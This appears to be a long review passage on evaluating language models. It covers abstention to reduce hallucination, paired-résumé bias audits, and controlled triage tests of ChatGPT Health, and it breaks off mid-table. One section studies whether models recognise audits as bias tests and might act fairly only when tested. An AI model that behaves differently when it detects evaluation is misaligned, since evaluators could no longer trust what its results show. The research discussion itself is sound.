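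### What each remedy costs

| Cause of the false answer | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know | Abstain when confidence is low | Some correct answers are lost |
| The fact is in a source the model could consult | Retrieve it before answering | Slower answers, and new errors from bad pages |
| The model misreads a page, or the page is wrong | Use only vetted sources and check each claim against the passage | No answer where those sources are silent |
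| The user's opinion sways the model | Have experts grade answers, and penalise ones that change with the user's opinion | The model may resist a user who is right |
| The question contains a false premise | Train and grade on such questions | Needless objections to true premises |
| The model lacks facts about the patient | Ask for them | Longer conversations, which some people abandon |

In the 2026 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way for a model to abstain. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice and declines if its two answers disagree. With Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28 to 9 per cent of questions, and correct ones fell from 71 to 61 per cent. Across the four leading models they tested, the published scores imply that the method loses one correct answer for every two to four wrong ones it avoids. That is worthwhile for questions about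 drug doses, but the method can't detect an error that the model makes the same way twice, which is likely if the error was common in its training text.

The other remedies can also do harm if a model applies them without judgement. A model that always objects to giving a child aspirin would wrongly contradict a parent whose doctor prescribed it for the child's Kawasaki disease. A model that always asks about medical history first would delay telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance.

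The scoring rule also handles chest pain poorly, because it gives abstaining a fixed score of zero, as if declining to answer did no harm. "I don't know" is a safe reply to a question about an obscure drug interaction, because the person can ask a pharmacist tomorrow, but it could keep someone describing a stroke from getting treatment. For urgent symptoms, a cautious model should recommend emergency care even when it is unsure of the diagnosis.

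A wrong answer about the dose of insulin can kill, while one about the date of its discovery is harmless. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argues that grading answers only as right or wrong hides this difference, and proposes a score that counts risky language such as dosages, instructions to stop a drug and advice about urgency. The score doesn't check whether the advice is correct, so it would also count a correct instruction to go to hospital. It could help decide which wrong answers to penalize heavily, if someone checks the facts separately.

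### Whether changed grading works

Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the penalty for errors, so that a model can guess when there is none and hold back when it is high. This would also reduce the disadvantage developers face for making models cautious. When they repeated the SimpleQA comparison with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, GPT-5-mini got 16 per cent right under the usual instructions. It got 22 per cent right when told to make its best guess, slightly ahead of o4-mini.

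The results were less encouraging when wrong answers carried high penalties, as they should in medical advice. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, each would have scored higher by declining every question. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

The small open models that Moon tested responded to the wording of the instructions but barely to the stakes. With the threshold at 0.75, they abstained on 20 per cent of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91 per cent. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. A medical chatbot that often declines to answer could therefore look careful while being no more careful about dangerous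 questions than about trivial ones.

Moon also tried a filter outside the model. The filter prompted the model to estimate how likely its answer was to be correct, adjusted that estimate using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the adjusted estimate exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter released 46 per cent of answers, and 71 per cent of those were right. Without the filter, using the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7 per cent of the questions. But a filter adjusted on one set of questions sometimes performed badly on another, so a developer who adjusted one on common illnesses would have to test it again on rare ones.

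Penalizing wrong answers during training can teach a model to decline every question. If the model is usually wrong at first, it loses points on nearly every attempt and scores best by declining. Once it declines everything, all its replies earn the same score, so training has no better reply to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse and cites several reports of related problems, including an "abstention trap". Other groups report success with similar rewards, so the collapse is avoidable.

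Developers have adopted the proposal only in part. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, which adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong one. That score rewards any guess with a better than even chance of being right, which is too low a threshold for a drug dose. In September 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* found that four of the best-known tests, including GSM8K, still gave no credit for declining to answer.

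## Paired-résumé experiments on language models

Researchers use paired-résumé audits to measure which groups a language model favours, because theory doesn't predict this. They submit applications that are identical except for a cue to race, sex or another trait, and compare the decisions. Economists developed the method to test human employers.

### The design and its human baseline

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan ran the best-known test of employers, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). According to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*, they sent about 5,000 invented résumés in response to 1,300 job advertisements in the Boston Globe and the Chicago Tribune between July 2001 and May 2002. They assigned typically White or typically Black names at random, so the two groups were equally qualified on average. NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial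 Names* reports that applicants with White names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with Black names about 15. The callback rates were 9.7 per cent for White names and 6.5 per cent for Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.67.

Kline, Rose and Walters used the same method on a larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sending more than 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), put the overall gap in that experiment at 2.1 points in favour of White names. Gao and colleagues cite a gap of 1.6 points for comparisons within the same employer and type of job.

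The method is easier to use on a language model than on employers. An employer who received the same résumé twice under two names would notice, but a researcher can send a model thousands of pairs that differ only in the name, with each résumé in a separate request.

### Bias before and after 2024

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 6,006 real entry-level job postings, with four pairs of invented candidates for each posting, or 24,024 pairs per model. If a model gives both candidates in a pair the same answer, that pair adds nothing to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. It advanced only the candidate with the White name in 953 of them and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. The callback gap is therefore

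(953 − 443)/24,024 = 510/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs should split about 698 each way, and chance would rarely shift either count by more than 40.

The table lists all the models roughly in order of release. Positive numbers mean the model favoured White names or men, and negative numbers mean it favoured Black names or women.

| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
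|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04* | −0.63* |
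| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67* | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60* | −0.67* |

The asterisks mark gaps that remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of models. Without that correction, 14 independent tests would have about an even chance of producing at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The race gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast and the gender gap for Gemma-4-31B pass the usual threshold but not the corrected one.

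No model released since 2024 significantly favoured White names or men. Gao and colleagues think developers' later training first moved models past neutrality and then, in OpenAI's case, back to it. But they tested only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, so the evidence for a difference between generations depends on that model. Two Llama models released four months apart had very different race gaps (−3.01 and −0.16), which suggests that a model's size may matter as much as its release date.

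Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap is larger than the 1.6 points for human employers. That comparison makes the model look worse than it was, because it advanced 91 per cent of candidates. Its impact ratio was about 0.98, against 0.67 in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. The most serious result by this measure is the gender gap for Claude 3 Haiku, which advanced only 25 per cent of candidates. If that is the average for both sexes, it advanced about 22 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.79, which is just below the four-fifths threshold.

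Names can affect individual decisions even when the average gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4 per cent, a larger share than GPT-3.5-turbo's 5.8 per cent. These differences favoured White and Black names about equally often, so they cancelled out on average. Some may be random, since a hosted model can answer the same prompt differently even at settings meant to prevent it. Gao and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

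### An audit with no significant bias

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested more recent models and found no significant bias. They wanted to check a result from Martin Lukk's study of how models allocate charitable aid. Lukk's models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of those applicants when ranking requests side by side. If hiring worked the same way, an audit's format could determine which group appeared disadvantaged.

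Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients, whose names came from a set of 40. Depending on the request, they gave a rating from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision or ranked four people. The 36 planned contrasts compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women with men, in each setting and format. None was significant after correction. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56 per cent of candidates, and the rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for White ones (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to +0.2).

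A test can miss a real bias if it is too imprecise, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule one out. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect of a chosen size. They used the sizes Lukk had reported, 0.090 points on the rating scale and 0.067 places in a ranking. In hiring, their data limit any rating advantage for Black applicants to 0.084 points and any ranking penalty to 0.052 places, which rules out effects as large as Lukk's. They disclose that they had to collect more data after seeing their first estimate to get the ranking bound.

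Smaller biases remain possible. The ranking tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.13 places in lending and 0.23 in triage, so they could have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's. The researchers also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to test their method. It reliably recovered disparities of 0.25 places or more, but not those of 0.05 or 0.10, which are closer to the sizes in dispute.

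Vohra and Ravikiran's results may conflict less with Gao and colleagues' than they appear to. Before correction, the hiring ratings showed a slight advantage of 0.047 points for Black applicants. For Qwen3.5-397B, which both teams tested, Gao and colleagues' gap equals about 0.02 standard deviations in favour of Black names, and Vohra and Ravikiran's rating estimate is 0.03, with an interval that just reaches zero. Both teams could be measuring the same small effect, although the yes-or-no decisions pooled across Vohra and Ravikiran's five models show no such advantage.

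### Order effects and recognition of tests

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the order in which candidates were listed mattered about as much as their race or sex. Being listed first helped a candidate by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The difference between these two numbers is uncertain, so the effect of order is not reliably larger.

The models could also identify when a request was an audit. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request was for. When the four candidates had identical applications and differed only in race, the models classified the request as a test of fairness or bias in 89 per cent of open-ended answers, and in every multiple-choice answer where that was an option. They had ranked all four candidates equal in every such request.

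This raises the worry that models treat people equally only when they detect a test. But the models also ranked all the candidates equally when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, and they labelled 89 per cent of those requests bias tests too. The ties may simply reflect the lack of any reason to rank otherwise identical applications differently. Either way, a side-by-side audit of such applications is weak evidence of how a model would rank real candidates, who are never identical.

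Vohra and Ravikiran hid the comparison by giving the four candidates different qualifications and rotating the names among them across many requests. When the models described these requests in their own words, they called only 2 per cent of them bias tests. When they chose from a list of options, the figure was 70 per cent, but it was 74 per cent for a version with no racial contrast, so the list itself probably suggested the answer. For single applications, the format that Gao and colleagues used, the models never described the request as a bias test in their own words. The objection that models may recognise the test is therefore weaker for that study than for audits that show identical candidates together.

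### Studies that find bias

An influential early audit, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), tested embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. According to Kitahara and Yamaguchi, White-associated names did better in 85 per cent of comparisons and Black men did worst. Keita and colleagues add that female-associated names did better in only 11.1 per cent of cases. These percentages measure how often a group did better, not by how much, so they aren't comparable with callback gaps. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses the data to also report how severe the consequences are. Embedding models don't write answers, so a chat model acting as a recruiter may behave differently.

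An, Huang and colleagues tested combinations of race and sex in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), published in PNAS Nexus in 2025. They split 25,000 real résumés for 20 entry-level jobs into work histories, education and skills, then recombined these at random into about 361,000 invented résumés, each with a random name that signalled race and sex. According to Keita and colleagues' summary, the model scored women higher and Black men lower. The differences were small, at about 1 to 2 per cent.

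An audit of race alone can miss this pattern. If a model scores Black men two points lower and Black women two points higher, its overall race gap is zero. Gao and colleagues created all four combinations of race and sex but reported race and sex separately, so some of their null results could hide opposite effects for men and women.

In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's study of job advertisements, women averaged 6.72 out of 10 with competitive wording and 7.53 with supportive wording, while men averaged 6.85 and 7.11. Women therefore scored only 0.13 points below men with competitive wording and 0.42 above them with supportive wording. Most of the change in women's scores remained when the researchers removed the job titles, so the description's wording was probably the main cause.

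Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" in job advertisements lowered Black candidates' average score by 2.20 points and White candidates' by 1.00. But White candidates had the lowest average with either kind of advertisement, at 6.16 with these phrases and 7.16 with inclusive language, so the exclusionary wording mostly removed an advantage that the models had given to candidates of other races.

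Keita and colleagues found that language models consistently estimated higher salaries for men. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, first in the role of an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior human resources expert. The average estimate was higher for men than for women in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Differences between ethnic groups varied much more from model to model.

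The men's versions also contained words such as "decisive", while the women's contained words such as "empathetic". To separate the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns, Keita and colleagues swapped the wording on 300 résumés and retested four of the models. In the recruiter's role, three still estimated a higher salary for résumés with a man's name, title and pronouns, and these details accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of their salary gap. In the expert's role, only one did. The masculine wording raised estimates for every model in both roles.

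*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little name-based bias in four open-weight models. Surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes made no significant difference to scores. Names from five ethnic groups in the United States made a significant difference in only one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra. For example, it gave one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's.

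The order of the résumés had a much stronger effect. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested had favoured the candidate listed first, so an employer can't apply one standard correction and would have to run each comparison in several orders and average the results.

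### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in so many ways that comparing their headline results can't show which difference matters. Comparisons within a single study are better evidence. For example, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) kept the models and résumés the same but made the hiring prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture.

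| Factor | Change within one study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gao and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini as well as GPT-3.5-turbo | A 2.12-point advantage for White names became a 0.61-point advantage for Black names |
| Cue | Keita and colleagues varied a candidate's name and descriptive wording separately for GPT-4o-mini as a recruiter | Masculine wording raised the salary by about 1 per cent; a man's name had no clear effect |
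| Prompt | Keita and colleagues told DeepSeek, as a recruiter, to use only the name instead of the whole profile | Men's salary advantage rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent |
| Format | Karvonen and Marks had three models explain their reasoning before answering | A racial gap of 6 to 9 points disappeared |
| Realism | Karvonen and Marks gave Mistral Small 24B details about the company | An advantage for Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points |

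The bias a test finds can also depend on which decision the model is asked to make. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Overall, the models were 14 per cent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them offered the woman lower pay. An audit of only hiring or only pay would have missed one of these biases.

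GPT-4o-mini seems to behave the same way, since it favoured women for callbacks in Gao and colleagues' audit and men for pay in Keita and colleagues' audit. But the pay gap came from the descriptive wording, so the results don't conflict.

A yes-or-no format can conceal bias because the answer rarely changes when the résumé does. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. If removing qualifications doesn't change the answer, changing the name probably won't either, even if it lowers the score.

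Audits can reach different results even when they test the same model. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two audits of the same version of GPT-3.5, one that found extensive racial and gender bias and another that found neither.

Some disagreements may come from mistakes in the experiments. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, the ratings of Black applicants seemed to fall by 0.32 points. They later found that their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications. With the same applications for both groups, the difference was 0.01 points.

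### Tests of remedies

Removing names helps less if the résumé contains other clues to race or sex. Karvonen and Marks added a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that human employers may also infer an applicant's sex from other signals in an anonymised résumé.

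Removing names can also change the scores. *Fairness Is Not Enough* compared résumés with names to the same résumés without them. Some models scored the named version lower and others scored it higher. An employer should therefore remove names from all applications or none, because a mixture would give some applicants an arbitrary advantage.

Models told to be fair showed almost no bias in simple hiring tests but favoured some groups in more realistic ones. Karvonen and Marks tried four fairness instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of principles. With a basic prompt, gaps in interview rates by race and gender were close to zero. When they added details of companies such as Meta or General Motors, or told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent, the gaps reached up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. Deleting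 the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. All these averages come from prompts with a fairness instruction, so they can't show whether the instruction reduced a larger gap or helped to cause this one.

Gerszberg and colleagues also found that instructing the models to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion didn't reliably reduce bias. Asking the models to give reasons didn't either, and it made them up to 40 per cent less likely to hire anyone.

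A model's stated reasons are also a poor way to detect bias. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's race or sex, but its explanations never mentioned either.

They had more success with a change inside the model. As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks gave models texts that differed in race or sex and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages, after scaling, gives a direction u of length one that tracks the trait. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction:

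v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. Suppose the two groups average 2 and 4 along u, so that b = 3. Activations at 1.9 and 4.2 both move to 3, while their components at right angles to u stay the same. The model can then no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart. Karvonen and Marks made this change at every layer and every token.

In four open-weight models, this reduced every measured gap to below 2.5 points, and usually to below 1. It also reduced the gap between colleges, although the researchers had found the directions with a separate set of texts that didn't involve those colleges. The models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

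This is the most promising of the three remedies, but it requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that uses GPT or Claude through the developer's service can't apply it. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and White candidates and only men and women. An employer would still have to check that the edited model chooses good candidates, because a model that picked people at random would also have no racial gap on average.

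### Age and disability

A name reveals little about age and almost nothing about disability, so audits that change only names miss bias based on either. Gao and colleagues kept age the same within each pair, and Keita and colleagues gave all 12 versions of a résumé the same age band. This is a serious gap in the evidence. The largest group of claimants in *Mobley v. Workday* is suing over age, and a meta-analysis cited by Keita and colleagues found that human employers in experiments discriminated against older and disabled candidates at least as severely as they discriminated by ethnicity.

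According to Keita and colleagues, Glazko and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it included disability-related awards, although an award should, if anything, help. Customising the model with diversity principles reduced the bias. The audit of GPT-3.5 that found no racial or gender bias did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation, so finding no bias on one trait is weak evidence that a model is unbiased on another.

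Age is difficult to test with matched pairs because older applicants usually have longer careers. If a 30-year-old and a 55-year-old list the same eight years of experience and differ only in graduation date, the older one has many unexplained years, so the test also measures how the model treats a late start or a long gap. If the older one lists 30 years of experience, the résumés differ in experience as well as age.

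### From a model to a hiring product

In a hiring product, bias can also enter or disappear outside the model, when other software extracts the text of a résumé, when the employer sets the criteria and the cut-off, and when a recruiter reads the ranked list. Roy and colleagues therefore argue that employers should test the complete system, including its rules, prompts and output format. Gao and colleagues cite the Workday lawsuit as a reason for their audit, but results for GPT or Llama provide little evidence about Workday's features.

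A stricter cut-off alone can make a small bias matter much more. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and one group's average is 0.05 standard deviations lower. The impact ratio is 0.96 if half of all applicants advance, 0.92 if one in ten does, and 0.88 if one in a hundred does. An audit in which the model selects half the candidates would therefore understate the disparity at an employer that interviews very few.

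The same cut-off can also mean different things for different models. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100. An employer that switched models but kept a cut-off of 60 could interview quite different people. The direction of bias could change too, as it did between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, so an employer would need to repeat its audit whenever the vendor replaces the model.

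## Controlled tests of medical answers

A medical vignette usually has a correct answer, unlike a pair of matched résumés, so researchers can count a chatbot's errors as well as compare how it treats different groups. They can also change one detail of a case at a time, or insert a false statement to test whether the chatbot flags it.

### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team led from Mount Sinai, a hospital group and medical school in New York, began testing how urgently it told patients to seek care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 scenarios written by the team. Each had one version with test results and vital signs and another with only symptoms and history, which made 60 vignettes. The team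 ran every vignette under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether there was a misleading cue, such as someone playing down the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to care, such as having no insurance.

Three doctors set the correct level of urgency using clinical guidelines. For half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The main results come from the other half, which had a single correct answer.

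| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

News reports concentrated on the finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52 per cent of emergencies. That figure represents 33 of 64 answers, which came from only four vignettes about two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers. It under-triaged diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin, in 5 of 32, so the overall rate would have been 16 per cent without the asthma vignettes.

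Running each vignette 16 times added little information, because the varied conditions rarely changed the answer. One of the journal's reviewers objected that the model wasn't "truly being stress tested 960 times". In response to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Pooling these with the original cases gives a miss rate of 17 per cent, but this is no more meaningful than the original 52 per cent, because the researchers didn't choose either set to match the emergencies people describe to chatbots.

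ChatGPT Health had the facts in these cases, so its errors were wrong judgements of urgency, not hallucinations. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, and in one version of the case had slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean that they are tiring. ChatGPT Health noted this warning sign, then reassured the patient because they could still speak in full sentences. It also recognised ketoacidosis but in five answers recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All five came from the version with laboratory results, and it chose the emergency department every time when given symptoms alone.

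ChatGPT Health was also too cautious with minor complaints. It recommended seeing a doctor for 65 per cent of the patients who could have stayed at home, for example with a viral sore throat. The rate was 95 per cent when the vignette gave only symptoms and 34 per cent when it included test results. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the chatbot never sent patients to the emergency room unless they had an emergency. The study's supplementary data contradict this. In 35 of the 160 answers for patients who needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, the chatbot sent them to the emergency room.

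The study found no significant bias by race or sex, but it could have missed a large one. Among the urgent and emergency cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 answers and white patients in 16 of 112. The data are compatible with Black patients having anywhere from half to more than seven times white patients' odds of under-triage.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also used seven scenarios of suicidal thoughts to test whether ChatGPT Health displayed its banner for a suicide crisis line. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers. In one scenario, it appeared all 16 times when the message described only symptoms, but not at all when the researchers added laboratory results. It never appeared in two other scenarios where the person had identified a method. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), senior author Girish Nadkarni described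 the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". These results are strong evidence of a fault because nobody has to interpret the chatbot's wording to tell whether the banner appeared.

### Whether the answer format caused the errors

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of [ChatGPT Health's] performance in real-world scenarios". A spokesperson also told Medical Economics that OpenAI had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access.

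The study's prompt did resemble an exam. It told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask questions first. Before publication, a reviewer suggested allowing open-ended answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the letters because they make scoring reproducible, but acknowledged that an open conversation might produce more hedged advice. They also argued that the true error rate is probably higher than the one they measured, since real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than doctors who write vignettes.

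In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the answer format mattered. They gave their own asthma case to five models, 25 times with lettered answer choices and 25 times with answers in free prose. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of its 25 lettered answers and in all 25 of its prose answers. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 lettered answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 6, and both did so in all 25 prose answers. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

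This result suggests that the letters caused the failures, but a replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not support that explanation. They gave the original 60 vignettes to six models in four formats. The last column below covers only the four emergency vignettes on which the 52 per cent figure is based.

| How the case was written | Form of answer | Acceptable answers, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
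|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, no exam instructions | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free text did slightly worse than the original prompt overall, and much worse on the emergencies. But in the patient's-voice prose format, the answer to every under-triaged emergency advised getting care the same day. The four-level scale has no option for "today", so the two language models that scored the prose classed this advice as "within 24–48 hours". A typical answer about ketoacidosis told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. About 60 per cent of all the prose answers to rewritten cases were conditional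 in this way. In a real conversation the patient could report the reading and get a firmer answer, but the test ended after one message.

The correct answer for the asthma case is also disputed. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers did not think the case clearly required the emergency department. If that doctor is right, 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 errors were defensible. The three doctors in the original study disagreed, basing their decision on asthma guidelines.

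Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the format affects the measured error rate, but they don't rule out faults in the models. The models wrote new answers for each format, so the experiment can't show whether the rise from 21 to 50 per cent occurred because they gave less urgent advice in prose or because the scorers read similar advice as less urgent. The models also under-triaged the symptoms-only asthma case most of the time in all four formats. An earlier version of the paper blamed format and "not model capability", and the researchers narrowed the title after the replication.

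They also tested general models through their developers' APIs because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region. On the same 60 vignettes without the added conditions, 80 per cent of ChatGPT Health's published answers were acceptable, compared with 82 per cent of the other models' answers. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies. This gives little reason to think that ChatGPT Health was unusually bad, although four emergencies are too few for a confident conclusion.

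Conditional advice is safe only if the patient can follow it. Someone with a blood sugar meter and a clear head can, but someone already confused by ketoacidosis may not be able to. Trials with members of the public, such as one at Oxford, are better suited than vignettes to measuring whether patients can follow the advice.

### Confidence and calibration

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, asked chatbots to judge the urgency of 112 psychiatric vignettes and to give a confidence rating. A language model had written the vignettes and a psychiatrist had checked them. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 15.9). They often justified these decisions by noting that the person wasn't suicidal or violent, even when the person could no longer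 look after themselves.

The chatbots gave high confidence ratings to 95.6 per cent of all their answers, including all 23 of their worst errors. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, there would still be about a one in three chance of all 23 getting high ratings, so this result does not show that the chatbots were especially sure of their worst mistakes. The problem is that the rating hardly ever changes. Only 53 per cent of the answers matched the correct level, so at least two in five of the high-confidence answers must have been wrong.

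Of those 786 errors, 763 were recommendations to seek care sooner than necessary. The chatbots identified 94 per cent of emergencies but correctly classified only 20 per cent of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. ChatGPT Health had shown the opposite pattern, doing best at the middle levels of urgency. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School had said in Mount Sinai's press release that language models are "least safe at the clinical extremes", a claim that now looks too general.

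ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was close to its accuracy on average, but it would have given patients no useful warning of wrong answers. Its confidence averaged about 79 per cent, and it was right 81 per cent of the time. But its average confidence was 79 per cent when it was right and 76 per cent when it was wrong. Once Ramaswamy and colleagues accounted for differences between vignettes, confidence did not predict accuracy. A patient with an asthma attack would have seen roughly the same confidence score as a patient with a suspicious mole, although the chatbot was usually wrong about the asthma and nearly always right about the mole.

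Other models have the reverse problem. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked several models for the probability that each of the Mount Sinai patients needed emergency care. Given one patient with an emergency and one without, the models assigned the higher probability to the emergency at least 95 per cent of the time, but most of the probabilities were poorly calibrated. If a model gives a 30 per cent probability to patients of whom 60 per cent need emergency care, a hospital can correct for it by checking past cases and choosing a lower cut-off. This correction does not work for a confidence rating that is almost the same for right and wrong answers.

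### Planted falsehoods

Patients and doctors sometimes unknowingly type false information into a chatbot. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, imitated this by planting invented details in clinical vignettes. According to Respan, a software vendor, each of the 300 vignettes contained one invented laboratory test, physical sign or medical condition. The researchers counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invention. On average, six models hallucinated in 66 per cent of cases, and in 44 per cent when the prompt included a warning. Changing the temperature setting, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, made no significant difference.

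These rates apply only to questions that already contain a falsehood. They don't mean that two-thirds of ordinary medical answers contain a hallucination.

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested five models on requests that rest on a false premise about drugs, such as "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than tylenol". Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen. The models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini went along with the false premise in all 50 requests.

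The researchers then added two hints to the prompt. One told the model that it could reject the request, and the other told it to recall the relevant facts about the drugs first. The table compares these hints with the warning that Omar and colleagues used.

| Planted falsehood | Model | Accepted it without a warning | Accepted it with a warning or hints |
|---|---|---|---|
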